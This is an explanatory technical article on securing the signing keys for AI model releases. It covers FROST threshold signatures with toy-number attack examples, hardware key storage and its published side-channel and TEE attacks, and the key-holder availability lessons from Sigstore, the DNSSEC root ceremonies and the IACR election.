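Here is the earlier example with holders 1 and 3 signing, with a challenge of 6 and everything modulo 17:

| | Holder 1 | Holder 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key share *s*ᵢ | 8 | 14 |
| Lagrange weight λᵢ | 10 | 8 |
| Hiding nonce *d*ᵢ | 2 | 6 |
| Binding nonce *e*ᵢ | 3 | 5 |
| Binding factor ρᵢ | 4 | 1 |
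| Combined nonce *d*ᵢ + ρᵢ*e*ᵢ | 2 + 3 · 4 = 14 | 6 + 5 · 1 = 11 |
| Signature share *z*ᵢ | 14 + 10 · 8 · 6 = 494 = 1 | 11 + 8 · 14 · 6 = 683 = 3 |

The signature shares add up to 4. The two combined nonces add up to 25, which is 8 modulo 17, so a single signer with the whole key would have computed 8 + 6 · 5 = 38, which is also 4 modulo 17. This always works because the nonces sum to *r* and the weighted key shares sum to *s*, so the total is *r* + *c*·*s*. Neither holder learned that the key was 5. Anyone could guess a key this small, so Ed25519 works modulo a number slightly above 2²⁵².

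Our developer's key holders would use the manifest as *m*. They have to check it before signing, because FROST produces a valid signature on whatever message the coordinator sends. For this reason, Connolly and colleagues recommend that applications check each message. If all three holders approve the hash that the build server displays, a thief who controls that server can get any manifest signed without stealing a key. It would be safer for each holder to compute the manifest from a copy of the model received by a separate route.

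### Why FROST has a binding factor

The binding factor complicates the protocol, but leaving it out would make forgery possible. Suppose each holder had only one nonce *d*ᵢ, and the group's commitment were the sum of the *D*ᵢ. Holder 3 is dishonest and wants a signature on a malicious model that holder 1 would never approve.

She opens two sessions with holder 1 at the same time, both for harmless messages. Holder 1 sends commitments to the nonces 2 and 9. Holder 3 can't see the nonces, but she can add the two commitments to get *R** = 11·*B*, and compute the challenge for the malicious model with that *R**. Say it is 6. Before she sends her own commitments, she tries many different nonces until the challenges in the two harmless sessions add up to 6, say 2 and 4. Holder 1 then honestly returns

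- 2 + 10 · 8 · 2 = 9
- 9 + 10 · 8 · 4 = 6

These add up to 15. If holder 1 had agreed to sign the malicious model with the nonce 11, she would have sent 11 + 10 · 8 · 6, which is also 15. Holder 3 adds her own part, 8 · 14 · 6 = 9, and gets 24 = 7. The correct value for a signature with the secret 5 is 11 + 6 · 5 = 41 = 7, so the forged signature verifies.

At real key sizes, finding challenges that add up correctly takes more than two sessions, but an ordinary computer can do it quickly with a few hundred open at once.

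In FROST, holder 3 can't prepare a target in advance. If she changes her own commitment in a session, the list *L* changes, which changes holder 1's binding factor and therefore holder 1's combined nonce. Changing the message also changes the binding factor. *R** is a sum of holder 1's combined nonces, so it changes with each attempt.

### Reused nonces and bad signers

A signer must never use a nonce twice, because in an ordinary Schnorr signature two uses reveal the whole key. If the signer in the example used the nonce 8 with the challenges 6 and 2, the two values of *z* would be 4 and 1. Anyone could subtract one equation from the other to remove the nonce and find *s* = (4 − 1) / (6 − 2) = 5 (mod 17).

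A FROST signer has two nonces, so an attacker needs one more signature. Suppose holder 1 uses the pair (2, 3) in three sessions with holder 3. Everything except *d*, *e* and the weighted share *x* = λ₁*s*₁ is visible to the other participants:

- *d* + 4*e* + 6*x* = 1
- *d* + *e* + 2*x* = 12
- *d* + 7*e* + *x* = 1

The only solution modulo 17 is *d* = 2, *e* = 3 and *x* = 12. Dividing 12 by the weight 10, again modulo 17, gives 8, which is holder 1's share. FROST doesn't require the signers to keep their messages confidential, so an eavesdropper could recover the share the same way.

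Nonces can be reused by accident, for example if someone restores a computer from a backup that contains nonces used since it was made. Connolly and colleagues require signers to delete each nonce pair after one use. They also build each nonce by hashing 32 fresh random bytes with the signer's share, which gives some protection if the random number generator is bad.

They also forbid computing the nonce from the key and the message, as ordinary Ed25519 software does. This is safe for a single signer because a different message always gives a different nonce. In a group, the challenge also depends on the other signers' nonces. A dishonest participant could request a second signature on the same message and change their own nonce, and the honest signer would then use the old nonce with a new challenge.

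One dishonest signer can't forge a signature in a group with a threshold of two or more, but can stop a session. If holder 3 sends 7 when the correct signature share is 3, the total comes to 8 and the signature fails. The coordinator can then check each signature share separately by testing whether

*z*ᵢ·*B* = *D*ᵢ + ρᵢ·*E*ᵢ + *c*λᵢ·*pk*ᵢ

where *pk*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ·*B* is a public key that matches holder *i*'s share. Holder 1's share passes and holder 3's doesn't. This identifies the culprit only if the channel is authenticated, since otherwise somebody else could have sent the bad value in holder 3's name. The individual checks take extra work, so the coordinator normally does them only after a signature has failed.

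A signer who sends nothing is harder to deal with, because a refusal looks the same as a broken connection. FROST relies on the application to detect who failed to answer. In both cases, the group can try again without that signer if enough others remain. A separate protocol, ROAST, wraps around FROST and produces a signature even when some signers misbehave.

### How strong the security proofs are

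Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who controls the coordinator and up to *t* − 1 holders can't forge a FROST signature, provided that computing *x* from *x*·*B* is hard and the holders got their shares securely. A large enough quantum computer would break the first condition.

Most of these proofs assume that the attacker chooses whom to corrupt before the protocol starts. A real attacker would watch first and then target the most useful person. *On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) addressed a well-known open problem by proving that FROST also withstands this kind of attacker under certain conditions.

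FROST2, a variant of FROST, uses one binding factor for the whole group, which saves work when many people sign. Connolly and colleagues advise against it because the signers who finish a session may not be the ones who started it. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (2026) describes an attack that forges a Schnorr signature by exploiting how FROST2 handles commitments prepared in advance. The original FROST reaches the second-highest of the paper's security levels when a central party generates the key, and the highest if every signer also has an ordinary signing key of their own. When the holders generate the key together, the proofs so far cover only the baseline level for both versions.

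### Who makes the shares

In the simplest setup, a trusted dealer picks *s*, computes the shares, sends one to each holder and deletes everything. The holders can check that their shares are consistent. For the line 5 + 3x, the dealer publishes *A*₀ = 5·*B* and *A*₁ = 3·*B*, and holder 3 checks that 14·*B* = *A*₀ + 3·*A*₁. Everyone has to see the same *A*₀ and *A*₁, and *A*₀ is also the group's public key.

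But the holders can't check that the dealer deleted the key. Even if it did, one machine held the whole key for a while, which is what the developer was trying to avoid. A dealer may still be reasonable if the developer already has a signing key that users trust and wants to split it without changing the public key.

With distributed key generation, the whole key never exists anywhere. Every holder acts as a dealer for a random secret of their own, and each adds up the shares they receive. For instance, the three holders might choose these lines:

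| Holder | Line | Share sent to holder 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 4x | 5 |
| 2 | 9 + 6x | 15 |
| 3 | 12 + 10x | 22 = 5 |
| Sum | 22 + 20x = 5 + 3x | 25 = 8 |

Holder 1 ends up with the share 8, as before. The group's secret, 5, is the sum of three numbers, but each holder knows only one of them and nobody adds them together.

This removes the dealer, but a flaw in many implementations let any one dishonest holder secretly raise the threshold. The security firm Trail of Bits found it while reviewing the FROST code of a client, Chainflip. In the example, holder 3 would use 12 + 10x + x² instead of a line. The group's polynomial becomes 5 + 3x + x², and holders 1 and 3 now have shares of 9 and 6. Combining these gives 10 · 9 + 8 · 6 = 138 = 2 instead of the secret, 5, so their signatures fail. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) reports that the flaw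 affected implementations of four protocols, including FROST.

The attack does not help the attacker forge signatures. But if it raises the threshold above the number of holders, nobody can ever sign with that key, and a group that hasn't tested the key may find out only when it tries to publish a release. To add the x² term, the attacker must publish an extra commitment, so the other holders can prevent the attack by counting the commitments and refusing to continue if there are too many.

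The specification of FROST includes a trusted dealer but no method for distributed key generation, so programmers have to choose and build one themselves.

### The difficulty with ECDSA

FROST is fairly simple because a Schnorr signature uses the key and the nonce only in a sum, which the holders can compute by adding their parts. An ECDSA signature contains the value *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r*·*s*), where *k* is the secret nonce, *h* is the hash of the message, *r* is a public number derived from *k*, and *s* is the signing key. To compute it, the holders must invert one secret that none of them knows and multiply the result by another. This takes heavier cryptography than FROST and usually more rounds of messages.

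Cryptocurrency companies put up with the complexity of threshold ECDSA because Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts have long used ECDSA. For most other purposes, the pseudonymous security engineer Soatok thinks the complexity isn't worth it (*Improving Geographical Resilience for Distributed Open Source Teams with FREON*). A publisher that signs models with ECDSA and wants to split its key therefore has to use a more complicated protocol or move its users to a new public key. However, the US standards agency NIST is now collecting threshold schemes, including ones for ECDSA, that produce signatures ordinary verifiers will accept (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*).

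### Attempts in open-source software

Soatok announced FREON in August 2025, with open-source projects in mind. He worried that a government could force a developer to sign a backdoored release. Published source code, reproducible builds and public signature logs make such an attack easier to notice, but one person usually still controls the signing key. If the holders of a split key live in several countries, no single government can easily compel enough of them to sign.

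FREON has a program for each key holder and a server that acts as the coordinator. The holders generate the key together, and FREON encrypts each share on its holder's computer. To sign, one person starts a session and sends its identifier to the others, who join with a single command. Soatok's example uses a 3-of-7 rule. FREON produces an Ed25519 signature in the format used by OpenSSH, a common remote-login program. Git can already check signatures in that format, so people who download a release would not have to install anything.

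In a later post, *It's a Cold Day in Developer Hell*, Soatok reports that key generation worked but signing sessions either never started or got stuck. He spent about 40 hours on the problem and got no reply from the maintainers of the FROST library he was using, so he decided to write his own.

He then needed a method for distributed key generation, because a trusted dealer would defeat the purpose. He preferred ChillDKG, a proposal for Bitcoin whose reference code supports only Bitcoin's curve. He planned to adapt it for Ed25519 and warned that the result would need a lot of time and outside review before anyone relied on it.

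In the Tor Project's *Discussion on FROST / FREON multisig*, a member of the team that develops Tor Browser, a browser for anonymous web use, shared Soatok's announcement and asked colleagues what they thought. The page records no decision to use it.

### No known use for AI releases

No AI developer or model host appears to have said publicly that it signs its releases with threshold signatures. NVIDIA, IBM and Google all describe model-signing projects with a single signer, whether that is a company certificate, a login account or an automated build process.

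Sigstore's public log can expose an insider's bad release, but only after someone has signed it. Requiring three signers could prevent the release if at least one of them noticed the problem. The two approaches work well together because the log would also reveal a signature from three holders who had conspired.

Researchers have proposed threshold signatures in related areas of AI. *FedPoP* (2025) uses them in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, to help participants prove that they took part. *HDP* (2026) is a protocol that records who authorised an AI agent's actions. Its first version signs every step with one key, so a signature shows that the issuer recorded a step but not which agent took it. When several people must authorise an action, they have to do so one after another. The planned second version would use threshold signatures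 so that a set number of them could approve at the same time.

An AI company may already split its signing key without saying so. NVIDIA's customers, for example, check its models against a certificate that contains one public key. The check would give the same result whether one machine held the matching private key or five executives held shares of it, so customers have to ask NVIDIA how well it protects the key.

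## Keeping keys in hardware

On an ordinary laptop, a signing key or a share of one is a small file that malware can copy. Hardware key storage is meant to prevent this. The device generates the key pair itself, outputs the public key, and has no command for reading the private key *sk*. When a computer needs a signature, it sends the device a hash *h* and gets back Sign(*sk*, *h*).

A security token, such as Yubico's YubiKey, stores one person's keys and plugs into a computer. A hardware security module (HSM) stores keys for a company's servers, and cloud providers rent out access to their HSMs. A secure chip stores keys inside a product such as a phone or a camera.

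Outsiders can't tell from a public key whether the private key is in a token or in a file on a laptop. Sigstore publishes two certificates alongside the public key for each YubiKey that its root key holders use. Yubico signed one at the factory, and it identifies the token as genuine. The token signed the other, which confirms that the key was generated on the token.

### Stealing the key and misusing the device

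A thief who takes over the computer that a token is plugged into can sign only while the connection lasts, whereas someone with a copy of the key can sign anywhere, at any time. But while connected, the token will sign any hash it receives, because a hash reveals nothing about the file's contents.

Only access rules can prevent this kind of misuse. The device may require a PIN, a touch of a button for each signature, or approval from a second person. Sigstore keeps the keys that sign its routine updates in a cloud key service and lets only its own automated jobs use them. This stops outsiders from using the keys, but malicious code running inside one of those jobs would have the same permission. OpenAI's workflow for signing Mac apps, which downloaded a malicious library in 2026, would have had this problem even if its key had been in an HSM.

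On 27 August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach Content Credentials to photos, in the format set by the C2PA coalition. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the camera could combine several raw images, including one from a camera without a certificate, and sign the result as its own. Adam Horshack, the photographer who found the flaw, later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. This didn't require extracting a private key, because the fault was in the camera software's rule for deciding which pictures to sign.

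PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon then suspended the service and invalidated every certificate it had issued, so honest photographers lost their credentials too. Trusted timestamps couldn't have kept those credentials valid, because the cameras had the flaw from the day the service started.

The revocation was also incomplete. A camera kept its certificate and could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The common tools for validating photos could check for revocation but didn't by default, so they still accepted Horshack's pictures. When he forced the check, the pictures failed. In May 2026 DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* still described Nikon as working on such features, while Sony and Leica already supported them in some cameras.

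### EUCLEAK

Hardware can also leak keys. In 2024 Thomas Roche and others at the security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack that recovers ECDSA private keys from tokens by measuring the electromagnetic radiation the tokens give off while signing. The tokens contained a chip from the manufacturer Infineon, whose cryptographic library had the fault.

Rearranging the ECDSA formula, *z* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *r*·*s*), gives the private key:

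*s* = (*z*·*k* − *h*) / *r*

Everything on the right except the nonce *k* is public, so anyone who learns one nonce can compute the key. For example, working modulo 17 again with *s* = 5, *k* = 8, *r* = 3 and *h* = 4, the signer publishes *z* = 13. An attacker who knows *k* computes *s* = (13 · 8 − 4) / 3 = 100 / 3 = 15 / 3 = 5. Infineon's library took a slightly different time to invert *k* depending on its value, and the radiation revealed the difference.

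According to Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024), the flaw affected YubiKey 5 and Security Key tokens with firmware older than 5.7.0, and the YubiHSM 2, a small HSM, with firmware older than 2.4.0. Yubico rated its severity as moderate (4.9 out of 10) because an attacker needs the device itself, specialised equipment and knowledge of the target's accounts. YubiKeys don't accept firmware updates, so owners can only get rid of the flaw by buying a new key.

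That rating is reasonable for most people, but a company that signs a widely used model is a likelier target for a careful attack. Kondziela (2025) points out that the attack would let someone clone a token, in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, an account of the consultancy NCC Group's work to reproduce EUCLEAK. An attacker who borrowed an engineer's token, cloned it and returned it could then sign from anywhere, and the engineer would have no reason to report a theft.

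### Attestation by trusted hardware

A token can require a PIN, but it can't run a publisher's own rules, such as "sign a manifest only if three named engineers have approved it". A trusted execution environment (TEE) can run such rules because it is a protected area of a processor that runs ordinary programs, and it keeps their memory hidden from the rest of the machine. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this separates three roles: the cloud company runs the chip, the manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

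The customer needs evidence that the right program is running in there. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it has loaded, provides it. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe how this works on AMD's server processors, where the TEE protects a whole virtual machine:

1. **Measurement.** A small separate processor on the chip, the AMD Secure Processor, loads the virtual machine's starting memory one page at a time and keeps a running hash. For each page it computes *D*′ = SHA-384(*D*, *p*, *a*, …), where *D* is the hash so far, *p* is the hash of the page and *a* is the page's address. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final value.
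2. **A key fixed in the chip.** AMD burns a secret into each chip at the factory. The Secure Processor derives a signing key from that secret and from the version of the firmware (the chip's built-in software) that is running.
3. **A signed report.** When the program asks for one, the Secure Processor writes a report of about one kilobyte and signs it.
4. **The manufacturer's certificates.** AMD's root key signs a key for each family of processors, and that key signs a certificate for each chip at each firmware version.

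The person checking the report needs a copy of AMD's root key from a reliable source, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. A valid signature proves only that a genuine AMD chip made the report, so they still have to read what the report says.

| Part of the report | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Measurement | It equals a value that the verifier worked out in advance |
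| Firmware version | It is recent enough to include known fixes |
| Settings | Debugging, which would expose the program's memory, is off |
| 64 bytes chosen by the program | They match a hash or a fresh random number that the verifier expects |

Suppose our developer writes a signing program that enforces the three-engineer rule and publishes its source code. The program generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts H(*pk*) in the report's 64-byte field. Anyone can then build the program, compute its measurement, and confirm from the report that the private key for *pk* is inside a program that enforces the rule. With an ordinary HSM, users have to trust the company's claims about the access rules.

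For this to work, everyone who builds the program must get exactly the same bytes. Even a date inserted by the build software can change the measurement. The measurement covers only what the chip loads at launch, so if the program later reads a 100 GB model from disk, the program itself has to check the model's hash. The chip will also produce a valid report for a program with a backdoor.

### What the verifier still has to trust

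Anyone relying on such a report trusts that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, keeps its root keys safe, ships firmware with no exploitable flaws, and issues genuine certificates. Asad and colleagues, who work at a company in this business, say that the design "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

Keeping keys in a TEE also requires some trust in whoever has the machine. AMD designed its TEE to resist a cloud company's software, but not somebody who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. In most data centres the cloud company also controls physical access to the servers, so customers who don't trust its software must still trust it not to tamper with the hardware.

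### WireTap and TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University demonstrated two physical attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail. Both use an interposer, a circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket and records the traffic between them.

A processor encrypts what a TEE writes to memory, but current server chips do it deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who watches for repeats can work out which encrypted bytes stand for which values, then follow a signing calculation closely enough to recover its nonce. One nonce is enough to reveal the key, as in EUCLEAK.

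The WireTap attack worked against SGX, Intel's older type of TEE, on servers with DDR4 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the attestation key took 45 minutes. The researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said the machine had "fully trusted status".

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the attack to the newer DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Chuang's team extracted an Intel-certified key, on which attestation depends, from fully updated Intel servers. This key let them sign a report for any program running anywhere, even with no protection. They also ran AI workloads on an unprotected machine and passed the check for NVIDIA's trusted graphics processors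 by presenting a report from a different computer.

The team recovered private keys from OpenSSL, a common cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 chips. This matters more for our developer than a forged report, because its signing program would do the same kind of work.

The attacker needs physical access and control of the server's operating system. A thief would have trouble getting both in a guarded building, but the server's owner already has them. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps such attacks out of scope, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan to provide mitigations. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory.

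Intel's consumer chips once varied the encryption on every write, which resisted this kind of attack, but they protected far less memory. Intel has discontinued that version, partly because it was slow, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers waiting for a robust hardware fix unrealistic. Some TEE users now accept reports only from particular processors they know are in secure buildings, which is sensible but means trusting the building's operator again.

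### A software attack on AMD's first generation

Physical security doesn't help against an attack that needs only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes how such an attack on EPYC Milan, the first AMD processors with SEV-SNP, extracted the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys.

AMD had designed the derivation to survive the loss of an individual key. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret *K*₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly:

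*K*ᵥ₋₁ = H(*K*ᵥ)

Firmware version *v* receives only *K*ᵥ. An attacker who breaks version 20 can hash *K*₂₀ to get *K*₁₉ and every earlier key, but can't reverse the hash to get *K*₂₁. A verifier who requires version 21 is therefore safe from that attacker. Shen and Qin got *K*₂₅₅, which gives the key for every version. An attacker who has it can forge a report that the chip runs the latest firmware, so requiring up-to-date firmware no longer helps.

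The attack requires an administrator who can replace the server's firmware, which a dishonest employee of a cloud company may be able to do remotely. Shen and Qin told AMD about the attack's first stage in January 2026 and its second in April, and AMD published a notice about the first in May. Asad and colleagues report that AMD has patched the initial flaw. The patch doesn't protect secrets that were already stolen, so AMD would have to revoke the certificates of any chip it knew to be compromised. Since AMD certifies each processor family separately, a cautious verifier could also refuse every report from a Milan chip.

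### Weights that unlock only on approved hardware

These attacks matter most when the person checking the report distrusts the owner of the machine. Suppose our developer also has an unpublished model, and a hospital wants to run it on its own servers. Once the developer hands over the weights, only a contract stops the hospital from copying them.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads in trusted hardware, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this situation. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the procedure. The developer sends the encrypted weights with signed conditions about where they may run. The hospital's software asks a server called a key broker for a single-use random challenge. The hospital's processor, and its graphics processor if the conditions require it, then produces attestation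 reports that include the challenge and a measurement of the running program. If the reports are genuine, current and consistent with the conditions, the broker releases the decryption key in a form that only that program can open.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public test suite is much weaker evidence because its 91 checks use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics processor. Passing them shows that a developer's code follows the standard, but doesn't test the developer's hardware.

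The standard also can't detect a stolen attestation key. A report signed with a key extracted from a chip looks identical to a real one, and OPAQUE acknowledges this by pointing to research on physical attacks. A hospital is unlikely to extract a key, but a competitor posing as a customer might, and it would have the server in its own building. The broker can later refuse to release the decryption key again, but it can't take back weights that the customer has already decrypted and copied.

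### Combining hardware with split keys

Our developer, which requires three of its five holders to sign, can reduce its dependence on any one make of device by giving each holder a different make. Suppose a thief can get at all five devices and has a 1% chance of finding a usable flaw in any given make, independently of the others.

| Devices | Flaws the thief needs | Chance of getting three keys |
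|---|---|---|
| Five of the same make | One | 1% |
| Two, two and one, from three makers | Two | About 0.03% |
| Five different makes | Three | About 0.001% |

No maker may supply more than *t* − 1 of the *n* devices, or a single flaw could expose *t* keys. The group therefore needs at least *n* / (*t* − 1) makers, rounded up. A three-of-five group needs three makers, because 5 / 2 is 2.5.

Different brands don't guarantee independent flaws. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports that EUCLEAK also affected the company's iShield Key 1, which relied on the same Infineon library. EUCLEAK could therefore have exposed four of the five keys in a group with two YubiKeys, two iShield Keys and one other token, even though such a group would seem to follow the rule. The group has to check who made each chip and who wrote its cryptographic code. TEEs have a similar problem, since Chuang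 and colleagues attacked both Intel and AMD servers with the same equipment. If the five devices are in different places, though, an attacker would still have to reach three of them.

Mixing devices is easy with a t-of-n signature check like the one for Sigstore's root keys, because each token only has to make an ordinary signature. It is harder with FROST threshold signatures, because ordinary tokens can't make the signature shares. A token that signs a message *m* computes its own challenge, *c*ᵢ = H(*R*ᵢ, *pk*ᵢ, *m*), from its nonce commitment and public key. FROST requires every holder to use the same challenge, computed from the group's commitment and public key. Ed25519 tokens also normally derive the nonce from the key and the message, which the FROST specification forbids. A holder would need a device that can run FROST, such as a TEE or an HSM that accepts custom code.

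Buyers of such devices often look for certification under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. This certification is a poor guide to threshold signing, because NIST was still collecting candidate threshold schemes in 2026 and had not yet standardised one. If a certified HSM offers threshold signing, the buyer has to ask whether the laboratory examined that code or only the ordinary algorithms.

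## When key holders are absent

Our developer needs three of its five key holders to sign a release. Holders fall ill, change jobs, lose their tokens or go on holiday without them. If three are unavailable, the other two can't publish a security fix, because the same rule that stops two thieves from forging a signature applies to them.

### The arithmetic of t-of-n

Forging a signature takes *t* holders, so a *t*-of-*n* group is safe from forgery while an attacker controls at most *t* − 1 of them. Signing takes *t* willing holders, so the group can keep working while at most *n* − *t* are absent. The two limits always add up to the same number:

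(*t* − 1) + (*n* − *t*) = *n* − 1

With five holders, the numbers of coerced and absent holders that a signing rule can tolerate add up to four. A 3-of-5 rule tolerates two coerced holders and two absent ones, and a 4-of-5 rule tolerates three coerced and one absent. To raise one limit without lowering the other, the developer has to add holders.

A holder under an attacker's control may also refuse to sign. If *t* − 1 holders refuse, the group can still sign only if the remaining *n* − (*t* − 1) number at least *t*, which means *n* ≥ 2*t* − 1. The rules 2-of-3, 3-of-5 and 4-of-7 just meet this condition. Under a 5-of-7 rule, which doesn't meet it, four coerced holders can't forge a signature, but if they refuse to sign, the three honest ones can't sign either.

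Suppose that each holder is available on a given day with probability 0.9, that an attacker has compromised each with probability 0.05, and that all of this happens independently. The chance that at least *t* of *n* holders are available is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from *t* to *n*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders from *n*. For 3-of-5 this is 0.073 + 0.328 + 0.590 = 0.991. Putting 0.05 and 0.95 in place of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the chance that the attacker has enough holders to forge.

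| Rule | Chance that the group can sign | Chance that the attacker can forge |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 3-of-3 | 0.729 | 0.0001 |
| 2-of-3 | 0.972 | 0.007 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.991 | 0.001 |
| 4-of-7 | 0.997 | 0.0002 |
| 5-of-7 | 0.974 | 0.000006 |

A single holder would be unavailable on about 36 days a year, and a 3-of-5 group on about three. A 5-of-7 group is only slightly more available than a 2-of-3 group, but forgery is about 1,200 times less likely. A 4-of-7 group is more available than a 3-of-5 group and less vulnerable to forgery, but it requires recruiting two more people and finding four signers instead of three for every release.

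### Holders who fail together

These figures are too good if the holders have something in common. Suppose two of the five work for the same company, and anything that disables or compromises one also gets the other. The attacker now needs the company and any one of the other three holders, or else all three of the others. The chance of that is

0.05 · (1 − 0.95³) + 0.95 · 0.05³ = 0.00725

which is exactly the figure for 2-of-3. The chance that the group can sign also falls to the 2-of-3 figure, 0.972, so the two extra holders have gained the developer nothing. If three of the five work for the same company, the company alone decides everything, and the group is no better than a single holder. Real colleagues don't fail in perfect step, so the truth for two colleagues lies somewhere between the 3-of-5 and 2-of-3 figures.

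Holders who share a country or a type of device can also become unavailable at the same time. A closed border keeps away everyone who must cross it, and a flaw in one model of token affects everyone who uses that model.

### Sigstore's five holders

Anyone who checks a model through Sigstore depends on the project's root keys, which authenticate its certificate authority and log. Sigstore's *A New Kind of Trust Root* announced that five people would create the keys on hardware tokens during a live stream on 18 June 2021. All five would sign the first version of the root, after which a majority of them could change it.

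Of the five key holders, Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway came from Red Hat, Dan Lorenc from Google, Marina Moore from New York University and Santiago Torres-Arias from Purdue University. A Tor Project wiki page later listed Callaway and Lorenc as both working at Google, so the shared employer had changed from Red Hat to Google while the list of keys stayed the same.

Hinds left the group in July 2022 and Joshua Lock replaced him, according to Sigstore's *root-signing*. Sigstore's *Merge ceremony branch ceremony/2024-03-12 into main* (2024), the record of a signing in March 2024, shows contributions from Lock and the four remaining founders, though three signers would have been enough. Lorenc was by then using an address at the security company Chainguard, which removed the overlap at Google. The project had planned to rotate holders after about a year and a half on average, but four had served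 for almost three years. The holders may have changed since then. Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust* still describes five key holders who are responsible for every change of policy, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* still gives the rule as 3-of-5.

Holding a key takes little time, but holders must be reliable. Sigstore asks its holders to be available for two or three scheduled signings a year and for unexpected ones. Anyone going on a long trip should take the token along or warn the other holders.

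All five have used YubiKeys. In January 2025 a project member, jku (2025), in *[root v12] yubikey updates*, wrote that the flaw behind EUCLEAK probably affected some or all of them. He saw no need to hurry, partly because an attacker would also need each token's PIN, but he thought the project should phase the old keys out.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

The best-documented case of absent key holders is in the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into the addresses of computers. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures to DNS answers, and trust in those signatures depends on one key at the top of the system, the root key-signing key. IANA, which manages the root, keeps this key in HSMs at two secured sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Davies (2020) explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that staff can't activate the HSMs without a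 set number of trusted community representatives, volunteers from around the world who hold the credentials. This rule controls who can activate an HSM, but each HSM contains the complete key, so the arrangement is neither a threshold signature nor a t-of-n signature check.

The representatives normally fly in every three months for a public ceremony, where they help sign the working keys for the next few months. Davies, in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*, writes that in ten years IANA had fixed every problem on the day. Then, on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in California, workers upgraded the lock on a safe, and the bolt wouldn't move even with the right combination. Drilling the lock out took about 20 hours over two days, partly because this set off its defences against burglars. *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (Davies, 2020) notes that IANA had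 a complete replica of the site in Virginia. IANA could have moved the ceremony there, but held it in California a few days late.

The pandemic was harder to deal with because it affected everyone involved at once. At the end of March, Davies (2020) reported in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that some representatives had withdrawn because of personal reasons or government or company restrictions, and that others could not get flights. He no longer had much confidence that enough would attend. One option was for IANA to use three representatives' credentials in their absence, either by having the representatives send them in advance or by drilling open the deposit boxes. Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that this "will shatter confidence" in the whole model.

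IANA chose the milder version. Four representatives sent their deposit-box keys to staff, who acted for them on 23 April while the representatives took part remotely. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) adds that the ceremony moved from Virginia to California and that only the minimum number of staff were in the room. The staff signed enough material for nine months instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again soon.

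Myasoedov had a point, because for one day the employees of closely linked organisations had enough credentials to activate the HSMs, which the rule exists to prevent. The representatives had agreed to this, though, and they and the public could watch. Signing nine months ahead carries a smaller risk. A stolen working key would already have had valid signatures for months to come.

### An election that nobody could count

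The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) elects its officers with Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots. In 2025 three trustees each held a separate part of the key material, and all three were needed to decrypt the result. IACR (2025) announced on 21 November that one of them had irretrievably lost a private key, through "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The other two had already supplied their parts, but nobody could read the result. The association cancelled the election and held a new one, which ran until 20 December.

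Thresholds work the same way for decrypting as for signing. A 3-of-3 rule tolerates two dishonest trustees but no absent ones, and the IACR had chosen it so that no two trustees could collude. For the new election it switched to 2-of-3 and promised the trustees a written procedure. Commenters on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that any two trustees can now collude, and one recommended 3-of-5. That would have kept the protection against two colluding trustees and allowed for two lost keys, but the IACR would have needed two more trustees.

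### Lists that expire

Absent holders can also prevent users from checking old signatures. A signature on a model doesn't expire, but users' software also needs a current list of trusted keys to check it. Suppose our developer replaces a stolen key in May, and an attacker who controls a user's network keeps sending the list from April. Every signature on the April list is valid, so the user's software can detect the attack only by checking the list's age.

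The Update Framework deals with this by putting an expiry date in every file, and software that follows it refuses expired files. Petrov (2026), who set up Sigstore inside a company, lists protection against this kind of replay among the reasons for using the framework. In March 2024 Sigstore's own files had these lifetimes:

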